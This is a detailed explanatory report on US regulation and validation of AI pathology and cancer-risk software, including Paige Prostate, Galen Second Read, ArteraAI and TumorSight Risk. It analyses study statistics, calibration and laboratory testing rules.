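The FDA has a good reason not to set a minimum sensitivity. Sensitivity depends heavily on how many difficult cancers a study includes, so a manufacturer could meet a 95% threshold by choosing easier slides. But without a minimum, outsiders can't tell how close a product came to refusal, or whether the FDA held two products to the same standard.

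### The pathologist reads first

Paige Prostate analyses each image in the background as soon as the laboratory has scanned the slide. Before seeing the result, the pathologist reviews the whole slide and decides on "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer" (more information is needed). The pathologist then activates the software. If it has found something suspicious, it marks the single point where cancer is most likely. Otherwise, the screen shows that the slide is not suspicious.

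A pathologist who has already found cancer doesn't need to do anything more. If the pathologist has chosen "no cancer" or "defer" but the software has marked a point as suspicious, it prompts them to look at the slide again, starting at that point. They can switch the mark off to see the tissue underneath, order extra stains or ask a colleague.

Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026) argues that this order prevents anchoring, in which the software's answer shapes the pathologist's first impression. It does so on each slide, but pathologists who know the software will check their work may still read a little less carefully over time, and a short study is unlikely to detect that change.

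The mark does not indicate grade. According to the decision summary, the device does not help measure or grade cancer, even when the software was the first to find it. In the earlier example of a biopsy with mostly pattern 4, some pattern 3 and a small patch of pattern 5, Paige Prostate might put its mark anywhere in the cancer, because it looks for the point most likely to be cancer, not the most aggressive one. A pathologist who overlooked the patch would get no warning. This authorisation does not cover Paige's grading functions, which pathologists used in Articulate Pro.

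Paige.AI also had to show that the product on sale is the one it tested. It released version 2.1.501 before the performance studies began and used it in all of them. The version is locked, so it does not keep learning from the slides that hospitals feed into it. If it did, the accuracy figures would soon describe an outdated version.

The company's file also included a traceability matrix, a table that links each hazard to the requirements, design features and tests that address it. Suppose the hazard is that the software misses a tumour on a blurred image. The matrix might link this to a requirement that the software reject blurred images, the code that rejects them and a test using blurred images. If a hospital later reported a cancer missed on a blurred image, engineers could use the matrix to check whether the requirement was too weak or the code had failed to meet it.

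This kind of traceability covers the product's design but not individual diagnoses. 21 CFR 864.3750 does not require the software to record what it showed the pathologist in each case. Other rules apply after a device goes on sale. According to the clearance letter for Ibex's program, FDA (2025), the company must report adverse events, put a unique identifier on the device and document every design change, including changes too small to need a new submission.

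### What Paige Prostate can do alone

Paige.AI's standalone study used 728 slides, each from a different patient, of which 311 had cancer and 417 were benign. The software identified 294 of the cancers, a sensitivity of 94.5%, and left 392 of the benign slides unflagged, a specificity of 94.0%.

Of the 17 missed slides, the software called nine benign. It flagged the other eight but put its mark too far from the tumour. The study counted these as misses because a pathologist sent to the wrong place might find nothing. If any flag on a cancer slide had counted as correct, sensitivity would have been 97.1%.

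The reference standard was less demanding. Pathologists at the institution that supplied the training slides had diagnosed every slide in the study, including those from 217 outside laboratories that had sent cases for an expert opinion. Their reports were used as the correct answers in both training and this test, so the software could have scored well while repeating their mistakes. Eleven of the 311 "cancers" were atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a group of suspicious glands with too few abnormal features for a firm diagnosis.

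Specificity was 96.7% on slides prepared at the institution and 91.9% on slides from the outside laboratories. In its summary, the FDA attributes the false alarms to blur, pen marks and other artefacts, and suggests that specificity may have been lower on the outside slides because the patients and slide preparation varied more. The lower figure is more relevant to hospitals that buy the software, because they are also outside laboratories.

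The precision study used 35 cancer slides and 36 benign ones. Three operators scanned each slide on three scanners, all at one institution. The software classified all 35 cancer slides correctly on every scanner, but only 30 of the 36 benign slides correctly on all three. Results for some slides also varied between repeated scans on the same scanner. A benign slide near the software's threshold can therefore change from "not suspicious" to "suspicious" just because someone rescanned it. With only 36 benign slides in the study, the true share classified correctly on all three scanners could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%.

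The value of a flag depends on how common cancer is, as with repeat MRI during surveillance. The table applies the standalone figures to two invented sets of 1,000 slides each. In the first, the software reads every slide that arrives, and 30% have cancer. In the second, it reads only slides that a pathologist has called benign, and 2% have a cancer the pathologist missed.

| | 30% have cancer | 2% have cancer |
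|---|---|---|
| Cancer slides | 300 | 20 |
| Cancers correctly flagged (94.5%) | 284 | 19 |
| Benign slides | 700 | 980 |
| Benign slides flagged (6.0%) | 42 | 59 |
| Chance that a flagged slide has cancer | 87% | 24% |

In the second column, about three in four flags are false. That column better reflects how the software affects diagnoses, since a flag matters only when the pathologist hasn't already found the cancer. The actual share of correct flags is probably below 24%, because cancers that pathologists miss tend to be harder for software to detect too.

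False alarms also add up within one patient. If the software wrongly flags 6% of benign slides, a man without cancer who has twelve slides has about a 52% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.94¹²), assuming the errors are independent. The errors probably cluster in badly prepared cases, so fewer men would be affected, but the share of patients with a false alarm will still be much higher than the share of slides wrongly flagged.

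### Sixteen pathologists, with and without the software

The reader study tested the workflow itself. Fourteen general pathologists and two urological specialists read 527 slides, 171 with cancer and 356 benign. They read each slide unaided, recorded an answer and then read it again with the software's result. Deferring a diagnosis counted as a positive answer because in practice it would lead to more tests.

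With the software, pathologists' average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Their specificity went from 88.4% to 89.5%, a change that could be due to chance. The average pathologist missed 18 of the 171 slides with cancer unaided and between five and six with the software.

On average, the software led a pathologist to change about 13 cancer slides from "no cancer" to another answer, and for more than ten of these the new answer was "defer" rather than a cancer diagnosis. The share of cancers that pathologists called cancer outright rose from 75.6% to 80.2%, which is less than the headline figure. Deferring is still useful because a deferred slide gets extra stains or a second opinion, whereas a slide called benign may get no further attention.

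All 16 pathologists found a larger share of cancers with the software, but the gains varied widely. The two who had found the fewest cancers unaided, at 73% and 75%, gained 24 and 19 percentage points. Excluding them, the average gain was 5.3 points. The specialists gained an average of 2.9 points. A hospital whose biopsies already go to urological specialists should therefore expect a smaller benefit than one that relies on generalists.

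The pathologists in the study always read each slide with the software directly after reading it unaided, so some of the improvement might have come from the second look alone. A control group that read each slide twice without software would have shown how much. Pathologists also use the product this way in practice, so the gain is a reasonable estimate for the whole procedure, but it may overstate the software's contribution.

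Paige.AI also enriched both the standalone study and the reader study with difficult cases, so that about half of the cancer slides had no more than half a millimetre of tumour. A study of obvious cancers would leave the software little to improve, but adding difficult ones can increase the measured benefit. Suppose, using rates invented to fit the study's averages, that unaided pathologists miss 18% of these tiny tumours and 3% of larger ones, and that the software prevents 70% of misses in both groups. With equal numbers of tiny and larger tumours, pathologists miss 10.5% of cancers and the software raises sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. If only one cancer in ten is tiny, they miss 4.5% and the gain is about 3 points.

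Enrichment therefore makes both the unaided pathologists and the software look less sensitive than they would be on ordinary slides, and makes the software's benefit look larger. The study also left out slids with blur, folds or other artefacts that made the tissue hard to interpret. This probably favoured the software, because such artefacts had caused false alarms when it worked alone.

In its decision summary, the FDA said it expects the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower" than the 7.3-point figure, for two reasons. Pathologists in the study could not use the extra stains they would normally order when in doubt. And a man with prostate cancer often has it in several cores, so a pathologist who misses it in one will usually find it in another. When the FDA announced the authorisation, it also said that the study had not evaluated the software's effect on final diagnoses.

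### Ibex and the cancers that pathologists had missed

Ibex filed a 510(k) for Galen Second Read with Paige Prostate as the predicate. Both programs analyse images of prostate needle biopsies prepared with the standard stain and scanned on the same Philips scanner. But Ibex's program analyses a case only after a pathologist has called the whole case benign, and it shows a heatmap of suspicious areas instead of a single mark. Ibex argued in its summary that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA found the two devices substantially equivalent.

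The easier route took about as long as De Novo. According to the FDA database, the agency received the submission on 2 May 2024 and cleared it 267 days later, on 24 January 2025. Paige's De Novo request took 264 days.

One of Ibex's studies looked for cancers that a pathologist had missed. Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, describes 347 cases (5,942 slides) from three sites, all originally called benign. The software flagged at least one slide in 202 of the cases. Two expert pathologists reviewed every flagged slide, with a third to settle disagreements, and confirmed cancer or ASAP in 46 of these cases.

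To estimate how many cancers the software had missed, the experts also read every slide from a random sample of cases. They found cancer or ASAP in two of 71 cases that the software had not flagged, and on unflagged slides in two of 46 cases where it had flagged only benign slides. Scaled up to the whole study, this comes to about 11 missed cases, so the software found 46 of roughly 57, a sensitivity of 81%.

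Specificity was 91.6% per slide but only 46.9% per case, because false alarms add up across a patient's slides. Only 14.1% of flagged slides and 23.0% of flagged cases were positive. Pathologists would have had to re-examine 573 slides to find these 46 cases, or about 12 slides per case. That might be worthwhile for finding an aggressive cancer, but some of the 46 may have been Grade Group 1 cancers, for which the usual advice would have been surveillance. The decision summary does not give their Grade Groups.

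About 16% of the men in this study turned out to have cancer or ASAP, a high rate for biopsies that a pathologist had called benign. In a laboratory where the rate was 5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 7% of flagged cases would be cancer or ASAP.

Press coverage of the clearance, which used the product's newer name, Ibex Prostate Detect, was less careful with the figures. CAP TODAY (2025), citing the company, reported a 13% rate of missed cancers among patients first diagnosed as benign. This appears to be the 46 cases out of 347, so it includes ASAP, which is not a definite cancer. Clarke (2025), in *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI-powered prostate cancer diagnostic*, described the 13% as the share of AI-identified cancers that pathologists had missed. That share was 100%, because the study included only cases that pathologists had called benign.

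Both reports also gave the heatmap a positive predictive value of 99.6%. That figure is for the hottest colour only, which covered an average of a quarter of the cancer on a slide and did not appear on some slides. On average, 31% of the pixels in the whole coloured area were cancer. That area included nearly all of the cancer, so a pathologist needs to check the cooler colours too, even though most of what they cover is benign.

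Ibex's reader study had a stronger design than Paige's. Twelve pathologists at four sites read 772 slides, one from each of their site's cases. They read each slide with and without the software, two weeks apart, and used the software first for half of the cases. The study also included many small and unusual tumours.

| | Paige Prostate | Galen Second Read |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 33,543 | 1,312 |
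| Benign slides right on all three scanners | 30 of 36 | 31 of 38 |
| Pathologists in reader study | 16 | 12 |
| Sensitivity, without and with software | 89.5%, 96.8% | 90.5%, 93.9% |
| Specificity, without and with software | 88.4%, 89.5% | 91.1%, 87.9% |

Ibex's program raised sensitivity by 3.5 points, about half of Paige's gain, and lowered specificity by 3.2 points. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. The FDA accepted the loss of specificity because laboratories can check suspicious slides with extra stains. The two studies used different slides and methods, so the figures don't show which program is better. Because there is no threshold, the FDA could find Ibex's program substantially equivalent to Paige's, even though only Ibex's had a measurable loss of specificity.

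The results for slides that pathologists had first called benign are more informative, because the product is meant for those slides. Pathologists had missed cancer in 113 readings, and with the software they corrected 41 of them, or 36%. They also changed 36 of 1,027 correct benign answers to positive. That is nearly one new false alarm for every cancer found, but half of the slides in the study were positive. If 1.7% of slides first called benign had cancer, as in the missed-cancer study, there would be five to six false alarms for each cancer found.

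Pathologists corrected only 36% of their misses here, although the software had flagged 81% of the positive slides in the missed-cancer study. The slides were different, and the software may have flagged fewer of them, but pathologists can also reject a correct flag. One pathologist corrected eight of nine misses but lost almost 12 points of specificity, while two others corrected none of their 11 misses. The published figures do not separate cancers that the software failed to flag from those that it flagged and the pathologist dismissed. A hospital would need different remedies for the two, since better training for pathologists might help with dismissed flags but not with cancers that the software never found.

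### Tumour scoring software and the missing grading program

The FDA had cleared programs that score tumour tissue long before Paige. Innolitics' 2026 analysis lists four, all cleared through the 510(k) route: two versions of Applied Imaging's Ariol in 2004, Tripath Imaging's Ventana Image Analysis System in 2005 and Aperio's ScanScope XT in 2009. They measure stains that colour particular proteins, the best known of which is HER2. Some breast cancers produce HER2 in large amounts, and certain drugs target it. A pathologist scores HER2 on an ordered scale by how strongly and completely the stain outlines the tumour cells.

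HER2 scores, like Gleason grades, are ordered categories that influence treatment, so US clearance for software that helps assign such a category was not new. But HER2 scoring is a much narrower task, because the stain already marks the protein and the program measures how much colour there is. A Gleason program works from the standard stain, which colours all of the tissue, so it has to assess the shape and arrangement of the glands, and it has no chemical signal to check its results against.

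According to Innolitics, the FDA had authorised 51 devices with AI or machine learning in pathology-related fields by 28 April 2026, but only seven of them analysed whole slide images. These are Paige Prostate, Galen Second Read, the four scoring programs and ArteraAI Prostate, which predicts a patient's risk. None of the seven assigns a Gleason score or Grade Group. In June 2026, Innolitics' list of devices under 21 CFR 864.3750 still contained only the Paige and Ibex programs.

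Discoveries in Health Policy's *Understanding FDA Regulatory Documents for Digital Pathology* (2026) reports that the FDA authorised a breast cancer version of Artera's software in May. According to their official descriptions, neither Artera product is intended to determine a diagnosis. Paige's program for detecting cancer in many organs was still under review at that point.

In August, the FDA cleared an AI tool from Leica Biosystems that checks image quality rather than grading cancer (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products*, 2026). It also cleared a platform on which pathologists view slides (Imaging Technology News, *Proscia Gets FDA Clearance for Concentriq AP-Dx*, 2026). No Gleason grading software therefore appears to have had US authorisation by December 2026, although a very recent clearance might not be on the public record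 yet.

Whether software is on sale is a poor guide to whether it is authorised. In September 2026, Leica added two more Paige products, now supplied by Tempus, to its online store for pathology software. *Leica Biosystems Adds Pathology Products to AI Store* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes the store as a source of research insights, but a laboratory could easily mistake a listing there for permission to use a product in diagnosis.

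A company seeking authorisation for a grading program might need its own De Novo request instead of following Ibex's 510(k) route. That route is for devices with the same intended use as the predicate, and neither Paige Prostate nor Galen Second Read is for grading. The definition in 21 CFR 864.3750 could still cover a grading program, because it includes software that describes the "characteristics" of suspicious areas, and a grade could count as one.

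It would also need to agree with the FDA on how to measure accuracy. The regulation's example measures, such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive value, suit a yes-or-no question like whether a slide has cancer. The regulation does not mention agreement on ordered grades or explain what should count as the correct grade when experts disagree.

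## ArteraAI Prostate: a risk prediction tested against patients' outcomes

Testers can check a program that predicts an event against whether the event later happens, so they don't have to decide whose grade counts as correct, as they do with a grading program. ArteraAI Prostate, from the Californian company Artera, estimates a man's risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer within ten years. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route on 31 July 2025.

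According to the FDA's decision summary, the software is for men aged 55 or over who have had no treatment, show no sign of metastasis and could have surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance. It puts each man in a low, intermediate or high risk category for each outcome. Men in the low and intermediate categories also get an individual percentage risk of metastasis.

Artera used stored biopsies from men whose later history was already known, which shortened the wait for ten-year outcomes. The evidence therefore reflects the treatments of earlier years. Most of the men had surgery, radiotherapy or close monitoring, so the risks don't show what would happen to a man who had no care.

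### From the biopsy to the risk report

A pathologist must diagnose prostate cancer before the laboratory uses the software. Suppose one of the hypothetical 62-year-old's three cancerous cores is 3+4=7 and the other two are 3+3=6. The pathologist picks the slide from the 3+4=7 core because it has the highest Gleason score, and the laboratory scans it on a Philips Ultra Fast scanner. Staff check that the image is sharp, has no defects and shows all the tissue, then upload it to Artera's web portal under a unique identifier that protects the patient's privacy.

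The software calculates a score and converts it into a category using two fixed cut-offs. If several slides share the highest grade, the laboratory uploads all of them and the report gives the highest category. The pathologist then confirms that the uploaded image contains cancer, approves the report and releases it to the doctor who requested it.

Disagreements about grade still matter because the grade determines which slides the software analyses. A colleague who saw only pattern 3 in all three cores would upload three slides instead of one, and the report might give a different category.

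The pathologist's final check is also weaker than it is with Paige Prostate. A pathologist can check whether a spot marked by Paige's program is cancer, but nobody can confirm a 6% risk of metastasis by looking at a slide. The pathologist can catch a poor image or a slide without cancer. But if the laboratory uploaded another man's cancer slide under the patient's identifier, the report would still look plausible. The FDA therefore warns laboratories to ensure that each image can be traced to the right patient.

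The portal also accepts clinical data, but the authorised version only prints them in the report. Entering a PSA of 70 instead of 7 wouldn't change the risk estimate. Artera describes its wider platform as "multimodal" because it combines biopsy images with clinical data, and it sells a separate laboratory-developed test based on that platform. Studies of a version that uses clinical data to estimate risk are therefore weak evidence for the authorised device.

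### Training, and fifteen scans of each sample

Artera trained the software on slides from 10,009 patients, mostly from clinical trials. Of these, 1,133 had developed distant metastases and 931 had died of prostate cancer. The number of these events matters more than the number of patients, and Canary PASS, the surveillance cohort, supplied 971 patients but only five metastases. The full text of the FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate* reproduces, also shows that none of the treatment plans in the training data was surgery. The later validation study therefore had to show that the predictions also hold for men who have their prostates removed.

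A separate study checked whether the software gives the same result each time a slide is scanned. Three US laboratories each scanned slides from 52 patients five times, on different days, for a total of 15 scans per sample. The software assigned 45 of the 52 samples to the same risk category on all 15 scans. The other seven included all six samples that Artera had classed as borderline because their scores were close to a cut-off. No sample moved between the low and high categories.

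For some patients, the risk category depended on which laboratory scanned the sample. Two borderline samples were intermediate on nine of the ten scans at the first two sites but high on all five scans at the third. A doctor who receives only the category, without the underlying score, can't tell whether a patient's sample is borderline. The laboratories all used the same scanner model, and the study repeated only the scanning, so differences in cutting and staining could add further variation.

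### Ten-year outcomes in 886 men

The main study covered 886 men from three US sites who were diagnosed in 2005 or later. Pathologists had put 42% of them in Grade Group 1. Among the men with recorded treatment, 36% had active surveillance, 23% had radiotherapy and 41% had surgery.

| Category | Men | Metastases | 10-year risk of metastasis (95% interval) | Prostate cancer deaths | 10-year risk of death (95% interval) |
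|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 144 | 30 | 28.1% (19.4–37.5) | 9 | 10.2% (4.7–18.2) |
| Intermediate | 214 | 12 | 6.6% (3.6–10.8) | 2 | 1.1% (0.2–3.7) |
| Low | 528 | 13 | 3.3% (1.8–5.6) | 2 | 0.6% (0.1–2.0) |
| All | 886 | 55 | 8.1% (6.1–10.4) | 13 | 2.3% (1.2–3.8) |

The 28% estimate is higher than the simple proportion, 30 of 144 men (21%), because many men had less than ten years of follow-up. Median follow-up was 8.2 years among those who had not had the event. The Kaplan-Meier method accounts for this by calculating the risk in each period only among the men still under observation. For example, 10 of 100 men might develop metastases in the first five years, and follow-up might then end for another 40. If 5 of the remaining 50 develop metastases in the next five years, a simple count gives a risk of 15%. Kaplan-Meier multiplies the chances of avoiding metastasis in each period, 90%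 × 90% = 81%, and gives a risk of 19%.

The method assumes that the men who left the study would have fared like those who stayed. If the analysis also counted men who died of other causes as having left, it would overstate the risk somewhat, because those men could no longer develop metastases.

The high category clearly identifies a group of men at greater risk. The FDA also found that the low category's risk was significantly below the overall figure. It drew no such conclusion about the intermediate category, and chance could explain the difference between 6.6% and 3.3%. The death estimates for the two lower categories are each based on two deaths. Men in the low category can still develop metastases. Thirteen of the 55 men who did were in that category, partly because it contained 60% of all the men.

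Doctors also need to know whether the software adds information beyond PSA, stage and grade, but the FDA's summary does not include a comparison. Under the risk groups usually used in the United States, set by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres, 313 of the men were low-risk. The software put 528 in its low category, so more than 200 of those must have been in a higher NCCN group. These are the men whose treatment the software is most likely to change, but the summary does not give their outcomes separately. If they did as well as the other men in the low category, the software could spare some patients unnecessary treatment, but if most of the 13 metastases were among them, it could lead to undertreatment.

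The study also did not test whether doctors make better decisions with the report. The FDA concluded only that the device "may help" to reduce under- and overtreatment.

### Calibration and the 72 African American men

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what happens. If software gives each of 100 men a 3% risk of metastasis, about three of them should develop metastases. If nine do, the software is poorly calibrated for those men, even if it correctly ranks their risk below everyone else's.

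The FDA's summary compares African American men with all the others:

| Category | African American men: metastases | 10-year risk (95% interval) | Other men: metastases | 10-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 of 10 | 35.6% (1.6–77.2) | 28 of 134 | 27.4% (18.6–36.9) |
| Intermediate | 2 of 26 | 8.7% (1.4–24.8) | 10 of 188 | 6.3% (3.2–10.8) |
| Low | 2 of 36 | 9.0% (1.3–26.3) | 11 of 492 | 2.9% (1.5–5.2) |
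| All | 6 of 72 | 13.5% (5.1–26.1) | 49 of 814 | 7.7% (5.7–10.0) |

If the 9.0% is accurate, African American men with a low result have about three times the risk of other men with a low result, and at least as much risk as men with an intermediate result. But the figure depends on two men who developed metastases, and it would have been far lower if one of them had not. The interval is 1.3% to 26.3%, so the true risk could be below that of other men in the low category or close to that of the high category.

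In its summary, the FDA describes the categories as "validated" in both groups, but also advises doctors to take the small number of African American patients into account. Data from 72 men can't show whether the software is well calibrated for African American patients, so the advice is sounder than the claim of validation.

The margin of error for a risk p among n patients is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 36 men and a true risk of 3%, the margin is almost 6 percentage points, even with complete follow-up. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 500 men. The study would have needed roughly 200 African American men in the low category, all followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 9% and 3%.

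The training data included 1,316 African American patients, so the shortage is mainly in the validation study. If the difference is real, one possible explanation is delayed treatment or another factor that affects the outcome but leaves no trace on the slide, so the software can't allow for it.

Risk within a category may also differ by treatment. Among men in the intermediate category, the estimated risk of metastasis was 2.1% with surveillance and 13.6% with radiotherapy. These estimates again come from few men, with one metastasis among 56 and five among 47. Radiotherapy probably didn't cause the difference, since doctors tend to choose it for men whose PSA or stage already worries them. But a doctor who reads "intermediate" as 6.6% for every patient could overstate the risk for some and understate it for others.

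The individual percentages need a separate calibration check. In the study of repeated scans, the average estimates ranged from 2.2% to 4.5% for samples in the low category and from 4.7% to 9.9% for those in the intermediate category. The risks observed in the main study, 3.3% and 6.6% respectively, fall within these ranges, which is mildly reassuring. A proper check would group men by predicted percentage and compare each group's prediction with its outcomes.

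Artera's later product, ArteraAI Breast, comes closer to this. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a validation study that grouped 1,271 patients with early breast cancer into four bands by risk score. The observed ten-year risk of metastasis rose steadily from 2.1% in the lowest band to 27.7% in the highest. However, the report that doctors receive uses these same observed rates as its risk figures. The figures necessarily match the patients they came from, so testing their calibration would require a second group of patients.

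In the breast study, the difference by race was reversed. In the high category, the ten-year risk was 6.4% for African American patients and 20.1% for White patients. The 6.4% figure is based on only four metastases among 63 patients. If the difference is real, a high result overstates the risk for African American patients and could lead to unnecessary treatment.

### Adding a scanner without a new application

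A US manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA for a change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices that their makers expect to update.

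The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact (summarised in Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found that it differed little from the earlier draft, except that the title now covers AI in general and not just machine learning.

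Artera's plan covers only the addition of other FDA-cleared slide scanners. For each new scanner model, Artera must repeat the validation it did for the Philips scanner. It must also add the scanner to the upload page, make the system check the image file's metadata and, if necessary, convert the file to a format the algorithm can read. If the scanner passes, Artera updates the label, so a laboratory can check the current label to see whether its scanner is covered.

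The plan does not allow Artera to retrain the algorithm or offer it for younger men. According to the FDA's classification order, Artera must file a new submission if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Marketing the changed device without one would break federal law.

The plan contains study protocols and acceptance criteria, but the public summary does not give the numerical limits. Data from the repeated scans show why the choice of limit matters. Average scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.74, and the cut-offs appear to be near 0.31 and 0.44. If a new scanner raised every score by 0.03, its scores would correlate perfectly with the Philips scanner's, but about ten of the 52 samples would move up a category. A plan that required only a high correlation would accept this scanner. Better criteria would cap the share of patients whose category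 changes and require enough test samples close to the cut-offs.

Such shifts have occurred in practice with ArteraAI Breast. Laboratories scanned 50 samples on both a Philips and a Leica scanner. The scores were mostly similar, but for three samples the category they usually received differed between the scanners. Another sample averaged 39.7 on the Philips scanner and 31.0, just above the cut-off of 30, on the Leica. The FDA cleared the product for both scanners and authorised a plan for adding more.

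Other plans can cover more than scanners. The eCFR includes a type of radiology software that uses machine learning to make measurements from scans, and its definition of the device includes planned modifications under such a plan.

### What 21 CFR 864.3755 requires

The FDA created a new device type, under 21 CFR 864.3755, when it authorised ArteraAI Prostate. The definition covers prescription software that analyses digital images to estimate prognosis in patients already diagnosed with cancer. It excludes software intended to make the diagnosis. The special controls took effect when the FDA issued its order, although eCFR's *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories* did not yet include them in August 2026.

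The requirements for labelling and training data are largely the same as those in 21 CFR 864.3750, including the warning about situations where the software may perform poorly. The label must also explain how to interpret the outputs.

The manufacturer must show that results are reproducible, including on difficult cases. For the clinical validation, it must use patients who represent the intended population and whose data were not used in development, and it must analyse relevant subgroups separately.

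Unlike the rule for Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read, 864.3755 does not require a study of doctors working with and without the software. It also doesn't explicitly require precision tests on more than one scanner. It sets no minimum number of patients or outcomes for a subgroup, so an analysis based on two metastases can meet the requirement. Manufacturers also don't have to report calibration or show that the software improves on existing risk groups.

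These omissions matter for later products because ArteraAI Prostate can now serve as a predicate. The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast on that basis on 4 May 2026, although the breast version analyses surgical specimens instead of needle biopsies and uses the patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status as inputs. Artera still had to supply a separate outcome study in breast cancer patients.

### TumorSight Risk: a prediction from breast MRI

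In October 2026, SimBioSys announced that the FDA had cleared TumorSight Risk through the 510(k) route. According to OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026), the software combines a routine breast MRI with pathology and clinical data. It is for adults with stage I to IIIA breast cancer that is hormone receptor-positive (sensitive to hormones) and HER2-negative. It gives a score from 0 to 100, a risk category and the estimated chances of surviving five and ten years without a recurrence. Patients can get the result before surgery, whereas ArteraAI Breast needs tissue a surgeon has already removed.

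The validation study also used past patients with known outcomes. Of 2,138 patients, the software put 1,815 in the low-risk category and 323 in the high-risk category. Recurrence-free survival at five years was 95.5% in the low-risk group and 89.6% in the high-risk group, and at ten years it was 88.9% and 69.6%. These figures are not comparable with Artera's because recurrence is a broader outcome than distant metastasis. The product also has an intermediate category, but OncLive gives no separate results for it.

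SimBioSys's study examined whether the prediction adds to what doctors already know. After adjustment for clinical factors, the rate of recurrence in the high-risk category was still 2.18 times that in the low-risk category, with a 95% interval of 1.35 to 3.52. The FDA's summary of ArteraAI Prostate does not report this kind of analysis.

Relative figures can make the difference between the categories sound larger than it is. ABC News' *New FDA-cleared AI tool could help predict if breast cancer will return* (2026) reported that high-risk patients had more than three times the risk of recurrence. At five years, the rates above imply risks of 10.4% for high-risk patients and 4.5% for low-risk patients, a ratio of about 2.3. Because the low-risk category is much larger, it would have more recurrences at these rates, about 82 compared with 34, if every patient had completed five years of follow-up.

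## Laboratory-developed AI tests: what a laboratory must check for itself

Artera sells two versions of its prostate cancer technology in the United States, ArteraAI Prostate and the ArteraAI Prostate Test. The FDA has authorised the first as a device. The second reached patients without FDA authorisation as a laboratory-developed test, which a single laboratory designs and uses. Artera has its own clinical laboratory in Jacksonville, Florida.

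| | ArteraAI Prostate | ArteraAI Prostate Test |
|---|---|---|
| US status | FDA-authorised device | Laboratory-developed test |
| Basis of the result | Biopsy images | Biopsy images and clinical data |
| What it predicts | Risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer | Outcomes, and whether a treatment is likely to help |
| What the laboratory running it must do | Verify the manufacturer's figures | Establish its own figures |

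Artera makes the broader claim for the version without FDA authorisation. That version can predict, for example, whether a man having radiotherapy is likely to benefit from added hormone suppression. Artera reports validating the approach in several phase 3 randomised trials, so the evidence for this version is not necessarily weaker. But there is no FDA decision summary for it, so a doctor can't look up an official account of its weaknesses. The summary for the authorised device showed how few African American men were in its validation study.

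Other laboratories can also offer the test. CorePlus, a laboratory in Puerto Rico, brought it into routine use in July 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *CorePlus Integrates Prostate Cancer Risk Stratification Tool into Digital Pathology Diagnostic Workflow* (2026). The legal position depends on who produces the result. If the local laboratory sends its images to the developer's laboratory, that laboratory performs the test and is responsible for its accuracy. If the developer supplies software for the local laboratory to run, the developer is selling a product, and the FDA's device rules normally apply.

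### Verifying a test and establishing one

US laboratories that test human specimens must follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a federal programme run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. The main rule on accuracy is the standard on performance specifications in the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR 493.1253). It sets different duties depending on where the test came from.

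A laboratory that introduces an unmodified FDA-cleared or FDA-approved test must verify it before reporting any patient's result. The laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy, precision and reportable range (the span of results the test can validly give), and check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients.

A laboratory that develops a test, or modifies an authorised one, must establish these figures itself. It must also determine the test's analytical sensitivity and specificity, including what might interfere with the result, and any other characteristic the test needs to perform properly. In both cases, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the laboratory to set up control procedures and document the work.

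A small change to a test can move a laboratory from the lighter duty to the heavier one. If a laboratory buys Paige Prostate and runs it on a scanner that the label doesn't list, it has modified the test, and matching Paige.AI's published figures on a few slides is no longer enough.

The rule suits blood tests better than slide-reading software. A Gleason grade has no "normal value", and a laboratory that buys ArteraAI Prostate can't wait ten years to see whether its own patients develop metastases. The laboratory can scan the same slides several times and check that the risk category stays the same. This tests precision, but not whether the predicted risks are accurate for local patients.

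CLIA's list also has no separate item for whether a result helps patients, but accreditation goes somewhat further. *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the College of American Pathologists requires laboratories to document clinical validation, especially for tests they have developed or modified. Clinical validation means showing that the result corresponds to a disease, risk or outcome in the patients for whom the laboratory intends the test.

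### The FDA rule that a court struck down

The FDA long claimed the power to regulate laboratory-developed tests as devices but mostly chose not to, a policy called enforcement discretion. It tried to end that policy on 6 May 2024 with a rule that added ten words to the definition of in vitro diagnostic products: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". *Ten Words We Won't Miss* (Gonzalez, 2025) describes what happened to those words.

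Opponents objected to both the cost and the legal basis. AABB, an association for blood and transfusion services, joined a coalition against the rule because it could have burdened laboratories financially and compromised care, according to its *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). The College of American Pathologists also argued against the rule. On 31 March 2025, a federal court in Texas vacated it, finding that the FDA had exceeded its authority. According to Silberman and colleagues, the court reasoned that the FDA can regulate a laboratory's physical devices but not the professional service of using them to produce a result.

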